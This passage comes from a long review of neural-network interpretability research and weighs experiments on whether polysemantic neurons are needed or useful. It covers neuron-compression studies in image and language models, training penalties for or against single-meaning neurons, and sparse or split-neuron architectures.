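According to Leiphone, Cammarata cut one early layer of InceptionV1, which no signal could bypass, from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, and each covered more than the neurons it replaced. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two neurons for circles replaced a larger set.

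Merging of this kind loses information. The curve neuron's activation alone doesn't indicate which way a curve bends, and ten neurons can't carry all the information that 480 did. The experiment therefore shows how a network behaves when it has too few neurons, but it doesn't show that single-meaning neurons can perform as well as shared ones at the same size. Testing that would require comparing the network's accuracy with that of a second ten-neuron network that mixes unrelated features.

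"Easily interpretable" is also a looser standard than "monosemantic", since a neuron with two clear but unrelated functions could be easy to interpret. According to Leiphone, Cammarata uses "clean" to mean that a network has a coherent, readable organisation, not that every neuron has a single function. Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis and judged the neurons' legibility himself. The size experiments cover only one family of image models, and the companion paper by Tigges and colleagues studies language models, so it is not a second check on these results.

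Apparent polysemanticity persists in some networks with better architectures. *PURE* (2024) found polysemantic units in ResNet image classifiers, which have skip connections. Its method separates a unit's meanings by tracing which earlier parts of the network activate it in each case. However, the study evaluated the separated meanings with CLIP, so, like Gupta and Kumar's index, it could have split a unit that detects a single shape into several meanings.

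### Meanings that grow out of one another

Cammarata calls the process behind the generalisation explanation recursive generalisation, because each new meaning can lead to further ones. In the neuron that went from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself", the first step followed spelling and the second followed meaning, so "iy" and "do it yourself" share neither spelling nor meaning.

Leiphone describes a similar case in vision. A neuron that first responded to rapeseed flowers came to respond to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Cammarata also retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret through training. They had come to respond to too broad a range of things, but each had spread to things related to those it already responded to.

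A chain of short steps can connect almost any two meanings, just as a word ladder turns "cold" into "warm" by changing one letter at a time: cord, card, ward, warm. A record of training is better evidence than such a chain, because it shows whether the neuron responded to "diy" before it responded to "do it yourself". If features shared neurons only because they seldom interfere, a second meaning could appear with no intermediate stage. To show that recursive generalisation is the usual cause, researchers would need to follow a random sample of neurons through training and count how often new meanings appear with and without intermediate stages.

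Even a complete record would only explain how a neuron became polysemantic; the neuron would still be polysemantic. If it fires equally strongly on "iy" and "do it yourself", its activation alone doesn't reveal which one is present. But the record would give reason to doubt that the network needed to combine them. On this account, the neuron accumulates meanings because similar inputs already activate it, whether or not other neurons are free.

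Cammarata has also reinterpreted the two examples from InceptionV1 that persuaded many researchers that networks store features in superposition. One is the cat-and-car neuron, which he thinks detects V shapes. Leiphone reports that it also responds to flames and jets of water from fireboats, and that round things, such as balls and wheels, suppress it. This supports his view, since a neuron that detected only cats and cars would not be expected to respond to a fireboat.

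The other example was a circuit that Olah and colleagues published in 2020. A neuron for cars connected to a group of neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to Leiphone, his team traced the circuit, removed connections from it, and found that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Both cars and dogs have this property, and the neurons' output feeds both the car and the dog circuits.

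Leiphone attributes the original mistake to the training data, which contained many more dogs than cars. As a result, when researchers generated the image that most activated one of these neurons, they tended to get a dog. Cammarata adds that this was the only circuit of its kind he saw, and that he knows of no other published example.

The historical case for superposition in InceptionV1 is much weaker without these examples, but interpretable neurons don't rule out further features stored in combinations of neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found interpretable features that don't show up in any single neuron, including curve detectors that earlier researchers had missed. Cammarata distrusts such features. In his tests, according to Leiphone, they responded several times more broadly than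 the neurons, so the autoencoder may have created them.

Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The same article reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture.

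### Compressing a layer of a language model

An experiment on a small language model had nearly the opposite result. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer transformer on short children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight strongest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. With so many neurons and so few active at once, each neuron tends to specialise. For example, one responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

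The researchers then used the middle layer as a teacher and trained a student layer to produce the same output from the same input. The student had 1,024 ordinary neurons and no limit on how many could be active. Its normalised error was 0.078, where zero would be a perfect copy. A network with as many units as the teacher, and the same limit of eight active at once, copied the same layer with an error of 0.01. The student was therefore a fairly good copy, but it lost some of what the teacher computed.

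To find which student neurons had taken over each teacher neuron's role, Korznikov and colleagues measured every student neuron's average activity on the tokens where the teacher neuron fired. They converted these averages into percentages of their total. For a typical teacher neuron, about 20 student neurons made up 80% of the total. In the other direction, about 150 teacher neurons made up 80% of the total for each student neuron.

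Korznikov and colleagues regard this asymmetry as the expected sign of superposition, but the second number largely follows from the first. If each of the 8,192 teacher neurons maps to 20 student neurons, there are 163,840 links, an average of 160 for each of the 1,024 student neurons. It is more informative that a teacher neuron's activity was concentrated on only 20 student neurons, which did not happen in a random baseline.

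The figure of 150 may also be too high as a count of meanings. Eight teacher neurons fire on every token, so a student neuron that responds to one of them will also appear linked to the other seven. The method measures which neurons are active together, not which teacher neurons' functions the student neuron has taken over.

The clearest example of mixing is student neuron 310. The four teacher neurons with the most influence on it had these roles:

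| Word the teacher neuron fires on | What it makes more likely next |
|---|---|
| "own" | parts of the body |
| "they" | verbs |
| "together" | "again" or "in" |
| "upon" | expressions of time |

Korznikov and colleagues describe these roles as entirely unrelated. In all four, one word predicts the next, but much of what a language model learns fits that description, and it would not help anyone guess the fourth role from the other three. Cammarata did not find this kind of arbitrary mixture in small image models. However, this single example doesn't show how many of the 1,024 student neurons are like it.

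Another result suggests that the mixing was partly systematic. Korznikov and colleagues measured the distance between the patterns of student activity linked to two teacher neurons, from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with no overlap. The distance averaged about 0.29 for pairs of teacher neurons that often fired together and 0.44 for pairs that tended not to. They conclude that the student absorbs features that occur together into the same neurons. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, features were easiest to combine when they rarely occurred together.

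The measurement method makes this result hard to interpret. If two teacher neurons always fired together, the averages for both would come from the same tokens and be identical, even if the student kept the two features on separate neurons. Testing the student on inputs that activate only one of the two teacher neurons would avoid this problem.

Finally, the researchers averaged the weights of the teacher neurons linked to each student neuron, counting stronger links more heavily, and compared the result with the student neuron's own weights. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, against 0.15 when they shuffled the links. They conclude that a polysemantic neuron's weights are a mixture of the weights of the features it encodes. The mixture is real, but a similarity of 0.60 means that the average accounts for only about 36% of the squared length of the student's weights.

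### Copying a layer and learning a task

The small networks in the two experiments had different tasks. The student layer had to copy every output of the teacher, whether or not that output helped predict the next word. Cammarata's small classifiers learned from image labels and could lose distinctions that didn't help predict those labels.

Suppose a teacher layer has separate neurons for spaniels, terriers, cars and trams. Each adds its own vector of length 1 to the output, at right angles to the others, and each input contains one of the four. A student with only two neurons lets each of them cover two features and add the average of the two vectors:

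| What the student's two neurons cover | Squared error in copying the teacher | Telling animals from vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniels and terriers; cars and trams | 0.5 | Always right |
| Spaniels and trams; terriers and cars | 0.5 | No better than chance |

Training a student on the task strongly favors the first arrangement, but training it only to copy does not. In a real teacher, related features may have similar output vectors, so merging related pairs would add less copying error than merging unrelated ones. But the copying error does not reward keeping the distinctions that matter most to the final answer.

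Copying is closer to the situation that the capacity explanation assumes, in which every feature is worth keeping. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a narrow layer will share neurons if it has to preserve many separate features. Whether an ordinary language model has to do this depends on how many distinctions help it predict. inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons per token, although a smaller share of their total, which is some evidence that they use more distinctions. Linsefors doubts that even a full transformer would share its MLP neurons, because sharing would cause interference.

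The task may not be the whole explanation, because Korznikov and colleagues also trained ordinary dense models directly on the stories, without fixing in advance which distinctions the models had to keep. For 100 neurons from each model, a language model wrote a description based on the examples that activated the neuron most strongly, then used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on other examples. Random guessing would score 0.5.

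| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer was as wide as the student and learned the real task, but most of its neurons were still hard to describe. So freedom to merge features made neurons legible in the image classifiers but not here. As with the low scores from 2023, though, some of these neurons may have a single meaning that the describer missed.

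Widening the dense model 32-fold raised the score by only about 0.1, while limiting the number of active neurons at the same width raised it by another 0.2. If the scores were low mainly because the model had too few neurons, the extra width should have helped more, unless 8,192 neurons are still too few for the features in these stories. Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks showed the same thing more clearly, because the researchers knew those networks had more neurons than features.

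The table also gives evidence against the any-size claim, that capable models need polysemantic neurons at any size. The sparse model's neurons are much easier to describe than the dense model's, and it predicts the stories equally well, though the dense model has only an eighth as many neurons per layer. This evidence comes from a small model of children's stories, and it holds only as far as such descriptions indicate single meanings. It leaves the same-size claim open. Across the 35 models that Korznikov and colleagues trained, the loss rose when fewer neurons could be active, and making up for a cut from 64 active neurons to eight took about 2.3 times the width. Losing polysemantic neurons need not explain the higher loss, because a layer with only eight active neurons can also add fewer things to the residual stream at once.

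## Experiments that penalise or reward single-meaning neurons

Researchers can also keep a network's size and architecture fixed and change what training rewards. If a network of a given size needs polysemantic neurons, pushing its neurons towards single meanings should make it perform worse, while pushing them away from single meanings should do no harm. One research group pushed neurons towards single meanings, another pushed them away, and each reported an improvement. Both only shifted the balance between single-meaning and polysemantic neurons, so their results mainly help show whether polysemantic neurons are useful, and tell us less about whether a network could do without them.

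### Discouraging single-meaning neurons

In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) switched off a neuron that responded to French text in Pythia language models of different sizes. This made the models worse at predicting French, but the larger models were harmed less. The researchers inferred that larger models may do better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons, so they asked whether discouraging such neurons would improve a model. However, larger models might also be harmed less because they have several neurons for French.

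To find monosemantic neurons during training without labelled data, they gave each activation a score:

score = (activation − average activation)² / variance of the activation

If a neuron's activation has an average of 1 and a variance of 4, and reaches 7 on a picture of a cat, its score for that picture is (7 − 1)²/4 = 9.

The obvious way to discourage a high-scoring neuron is to replace its activation with its average during training. The later layers then learn to manage without it. But Wang and colleagues showed that, depending on how one does this, the earlier layers either learn nothing or learn to make the neuron fire more strongly. Their alternative, reverse deactivation, computes

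replacement = −activation + (average + activation)

and treats the part in brackets as a constant when adjusting the weights. For the cat picture, the replacement is −7 + 8 = 1, which is the average. If an output of 2 would reduce the error, the only way to get there is to lower the activation from 7 to 6. Training therefore weakens the response that it would otherwise have strengthened.

They tested the method while fine-tuning pretrained networks. The basic version acted on only the highest-scoring neuron in each batch of examples. The table compares it with the simpler replacement that strengthens the neuron.

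| Network and task | Original | Simple replacement | Reverse deactivation | Same, with tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, language tasks (average score) | 79.6 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Small Swin, image labels (% correct) | 80.9 | 81.0 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| Large Swin, image labels (% correct) | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| ConvGRU, rainfall forecasts (error; lower is better) | 1003.41 | 1003.40 | 1003.25 | 998.81 |

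The improvements are small, though Wang and colleagues report that they are statistically significant on all three datasets. On the image task, the simple replacement did almost as well as reverse deactivation, even though it slightly raised the neuron scores it was supposed to lower when measured on the large Swin network. Most of the gain on images therefore can't come from having fewer high-scoring neurons. Reverse deactivation had a clearer advantage on the language tasks, but two of the nine task scores rose by 2.4 and 1.8 points, while the other seven rose by only 1.2 points in total. The tuned version also benefited from a search for good settings.

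### What the score measures

The score contains no information about meaning. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its average is p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its score when it fires is (1 − p)/p:

| Neuron | Share of inputs on which it fires | Score when it fires |
|---|---|---|
| One common meaning | 10% | 9 |
| One rare meaning | 1% | 99 |
| Two unrelated rare meanings | 2% | 49 |

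The polysemantic neuron in the last row scores more than five times as high as the monosemantic neuron in the first. The score measures how rarely and how strongly a neuron fires, which is a form of activation sparsity.

Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, checked the score against labelled text. They looked for the Pythia neurons whose activations best identified one of nine categories, such as nine human languages. These neurons generally scored higher on their own category than on the others, and higher than randomly chosen neurons. The check works partly because it uses a few broad categories. If all nine are equally common, a neuron for one language fires on a ninth of the inputs and scores 8, while a neuron for two languages scores 3.5. The score then reflects the number of meanings, but in ordinary training text some features are thousands of times as common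 as others.

The same paper reports that scores fall as models grow from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and concludes that larger models are less monosemantic. But a neuron with one meaning that cuts across the categories, such as "a date", would not respond more strongly to any one of the nine languages, so it would look polysemantic in this analysis. Larger models may have more such neurons.

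### A penalty during pretraining

*Learning Towards Emergence* also moved the experiment from fine-tuning to pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes from scratch, for a tenth of the usual number of steps. In two middle layers, they added a penalty that pulled the highest-scoring 2% of activations towards their averages. They compared the results with those of ordinary training, dropout, and reverse deactivation.

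The table gives the change in average accuracy on three question-answering tests, relative to ordinary training. In each cell, the first figure is for prompts without examples and the second is for prompts with five examples.

| Parameters | New penalty | Dropout | Reverse deactivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | +2.3% / +4.7% | −0.4% / +0.4% | −16% / −9.7% |
| 410 million | +1.7% / +1.3% | +1.7% / −0.2% | −7.3% / −5.5% |
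| 2.8 billion | +1.9% / +1.0% | +0.8% / +0.2% | −3.6% / −3.5% |

These are relative changes, and without examples the penalty's gain was about one percentage point at each size. One of the three tests, ARC-Challenge, provides little evidence because the models got only 17% to 24% of its questions right, and guessing among four options would give about 25%. On the easier questions from the same collection, where the models did better than chance, the penalty lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons, by up to 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that monosemantic neurons work like memorised answers, which help with easy questions but hinder with hard ones. If so, discouraging these neurons would improve accuracy on hard questions but lower it on easy ones.

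Reverse deactivation had the same aim as the new penalty but made every model worse. Wang and colleagues explain that it relies on a neuron's strong response being useful, which is often untrue early in training. It may work better later, since these models had completed only a tenth of their training. The contrast still shows that how researchers discourage high scores can matter more than whether they do.

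The gains could also come from ordinary regularisation, meaning any constraint on training that keeps a network from relying too heavily on particular details. Dropout, a standard example, equalled the penalty in only one of six comparisons. But the researchers tried it at a single strength, and it works differently, by switching units off at random. A closer control would pull as many activations towards their averages as the penalty does, but choose them at random.

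Another problem is that they applied the penalty to the outputs of whole transformer blocks. In a standard transformer, these outputs form the residual stream, whose individual dimensions have no special status. The experiment therefore provides little direct evidence about MLP neurons.

### Encouraging decorrelated activations

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They first disputed the premise that larger models are less monosemantic, using an earlier measure based on each neuron's input weights and bias. In the Pythia family, the 410-million-parameter model scored as more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion one, but the 1-billion model scored as less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. In the GPT-2 family, the two largest models scored higher than the medium one.

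Their next experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They added a penalty on similar activations for different inputs, which they took as a way to encourage monosemantic neurons. As a control, they used an L1 penalty on activations instead. The tests covered toxic prompts, the reframing of negative thoughts, and sycophancy, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer met the criteria. The table shows the average percentage of acceptable answers over the three tests.

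| Model | DPO | DPO with L1 penalty | DPO with decorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.6 | 37.0 | 43.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 55.8 | 52.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 49.2 | 50.9 | 53.0 |

Decorrelation outperformed plain DPO in all nine combinations of model and test, and outperformed the L1 penalty in eight. These gains are much larger than those from discouraging high scores, though the tests are narrower and depend on one judge model.

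It is doubtful that decorrelation made neurons more monosemantic. Yan and colleagues measured decorrelation as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activations for two inputs, which stays the same when all the activations are rotated together. In the earlier example of cat and car features rotated away from the neuron axes, the activations for a cat and for a car are perfectly decorrelated, yet both neurons respond to both things. The measure can show that a layer separates inputs, but not whether it uses single-meaning neurons to do so. Yan and colleagues also took activations from only one of the two values that a gated neuron multiplies together.

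As further evidence, the researchers report that the penalty made activity more uneven across a layer's units, which they interpret as sparsity. In the last layer of a model trained on the toxicity data, the most prominent units promoted words such as "killed", "attacked" and "injured". The words promoted by the most prominent units in earlier layers formed no clear theme.

They argue that decorrelation improves results by making the model learn more varied features, which counters DPO's tendency to overfit when there are few preference pairs. This is ordinary regularisation, so their explanation doesn't depend on single-meaning neurons either. Regularisation is also the alternative explanation for the experiments with the opposite aim.

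The two sets of results are therefore compatible. One group reduced rare, strong activations, while the other made activations for different inputs less alike. Neither counted how many meanings neurons had before and after. In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang and colleagues accept the criticism that their score lacked experimental support, so they tested it against labelled text. Both groups note that the measure based on weights and biases doesn't work for models without biases. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Yan and colleagues found benefits from monosemanticity, and say that research on its effects is at an early stage.

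### Networks designed for single-meaning neurons

A more direct approach is to build a network whose design favours single-meaning neurons and see how well it performs. In 2022, Elhage and others replaced the usual activation function in a transformer's MLP layers with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax divides a total of 1 among the layer's neurons, giving much larger shares to larger inputs, and each neuron's output is its input multiplied by its share. In a layer of four neurons, inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) give the first neuron an output of about 3.8. Inputs of (4, 4, 0, 0) give the first two neurons about 2 each, and inputs of (1, 1, 1, 1) give every neuron 0.25. A feature spread over several neurons therefore comes out weaker than one with its own neuron.

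*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) summarises the SoLU result as a larger share of neurons that respond to a single concept, with no loss in language modelling performance. This appears to count against the same-size claim, but the network also needed a normalisation step after the SoLU to perform well, and that step can amplify small activations again. Elhage and others suspected that the network was using this step to carry more features in superposition, at activations too small to notice when people inspected the neurons.

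In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily combine many unrelated signals. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero at once.

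They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

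Some units in these circuits had exactly one meaning across all the training text. But especially in harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A small amount of superposition might be "fundamentally advantageous", which would favour the claim that polysemantic units are useful in models of any size. Or the models might still be too narrow, with thousands of units where sparse autoencoders have millions, which would fit the capacity explanation.

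Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined individual surviving weights. They removed a weight, had a language model write a rule for where this changed the predictions, and then restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if restoring the weight there undid at least three-quarters of the harm and restoring it everywhere else undid at most a quarter. In repeated tests on new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in the model by Gao and colleagues passed reliably. In another pair of models with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse version and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparse training made individual weights easier to explain, but most still had no short description that worked.

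Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Much of the difference arises because graphics chips process full tables of weights efficiently and scattered nonzero weights poorly. Their training method also left many neurons permanently inactive. The extra computation is therefore a poor guide to how many extra neurons a network would need if each had one meaning. Korznikov and colleagues limited the number of active neurons instead of weights in story-writing transformers, and a moderate increase in width made up for the loss in performance.

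When Gao and colleagues made a model sparser without changing its total size, its predictions became worse and its circuits smaller. This resembles what the same-size claim predicts, but the sparser model also had fewer usable weights, which would hurt performance whatever its neurons meant. When they widened the model and kept the number of nonzero weights constant, so that each neuron had fewer connections on average, both its predictions and its circuits improved, as one would expect if a shortage of neurons had been forcing each one to carry several meanings.

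### Splitting neurons after training

Researchers can also start from a finished network and divide its polysemantic neurons. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, do this for image models without changing any prediction. For one neuron, their method collects the image regions that activate it most strongly and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed. Regions with similar contributions form a cluster, and each cluster becomes a subunit. Suppose the neuron's input is

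2 × fur + 2 × wheel + 1 × edge − 1

and the strongest regions fall into a cluster driven by "fur" and another driven by "wheel". The method then creates two subunits:

subunit A = 2 × fur + 0.5 × edge − 0.5
subunit B = 2 × wheel + 0.5 × edge − 0.5

"Edge" contributes about equally to both clusters, so each subunit gets half of its weight. The two subunits always add up to the original input, so the split doesn't change the model's output, whereas sparse autoencoders and similar tools change it slightly. Bağcı and colleagues report that the subunits are at least as monosemantic as the features of competing methods.

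Exact agreement doesn't show that the division is meaningful, because any way of dividing the weights would add up to the same total. Evidence for that has to come from the separate measurements of monosemanticity. If the subunits have single meanings, the method shows that a larger network can match the original without polysemantic units at that point, which is evidence against the any-size claim. The method doesn't test the same-size claim, because it replaces one unit with several.

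Even against the claim that networks of any size need polysemantic neurons, the evidence is incomplete when a nonlinear function follows the neuron. The network then has to add the subunits together before applying that function, and their sum is the original polysemantic neuron. If no such function follows, the next layer can use the subunits' outputs directly and no longer needs the shared neuron.

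*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) went further and let the separated concepts change the predictions. It used a type of image classifier called a QPM, which scores each class by adding up at most about five features. There are fewer features than classes, so classes have to share them. If a feature responds to both the white heads of gulls and the headlights of cars, a photograph of a car also raises the score for gulls.

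MonoQPM leaves the trained network unchanged but separates each feature into concepts, based on patterns of which internal units are on or off. It then assigns each class only the concept it needs, so headlights no longer count as evidence for a gull. On a dataset that combined photographs of birds and cars, every feature that had been used for both separated cleanly into a bird concept and a car concept.

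To measure the benefit, Norrenbrock and colleagues used conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels with a guaranteed chance of including the correct one. Smaller sets are more useful. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, MonoQPM's sets were 66% as large as the original model's when the guaranteed chance was 88%. The method used to build these sets is especially sensitive to small false scores, which splitting removes. But splitting also improved results under a less sensitive method, whereas rescaling the original model's scores improved results under one method and worsened them under the other.

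Shared features therefore harmed this classifier, and adding units could undo the harm. Norrenbrock and colleagues also cite earlier work in which splitting neurons improved predictions. But MonoQPM separates only the final features, so the layers below may still contain polysemantic neurons. Like DUNE, it also adds units, so its results can't show that single-meaning neurons would do as well in a network of the original size.

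The table sets out what each experiment held constant and which version of the claim it tests.

| Study | What changed | Size and computation held fixed? | Effect on performance | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Discouraged rare, strong activations in fine-tuning | Size yes; slightly more computation in training | Small gains, partly matched by a control that raised the scores | Usefulness |
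| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Penalised the highest-scoring 2% of activations in pretraining | Size yes; 1.5–3.4% more time per step | About one point better on three tests without examples; mostly worse on easier questions | Usefulness |
| Yan and colleagues | Made activations for different inputs less alike | Size yes; one extra training penalty | Better than plain DPO in all nine comparisons | Usefulness, but the measure ignores neurons' meanings |
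| Elhage and others, SoLU | Activation function that favours one neuron per feature | Size roughly | No loss | Same-size, unless small activations hide sharing |
| Gao and colleagues | Set most weights to zero | No; 100–1,000 times the computation for comparable ability | Worse at a fixed total size; better with more width | Any-size |
| Bağcı and colleagues | Split neurons into subunits that add up to the original | No; more units | None, by design | Any-size |
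| Norrenbrock and colleagues | Split final features and predicted from the parts | No; more units | Label sets 66% as large on ImageNet | Any-size and usefulness |
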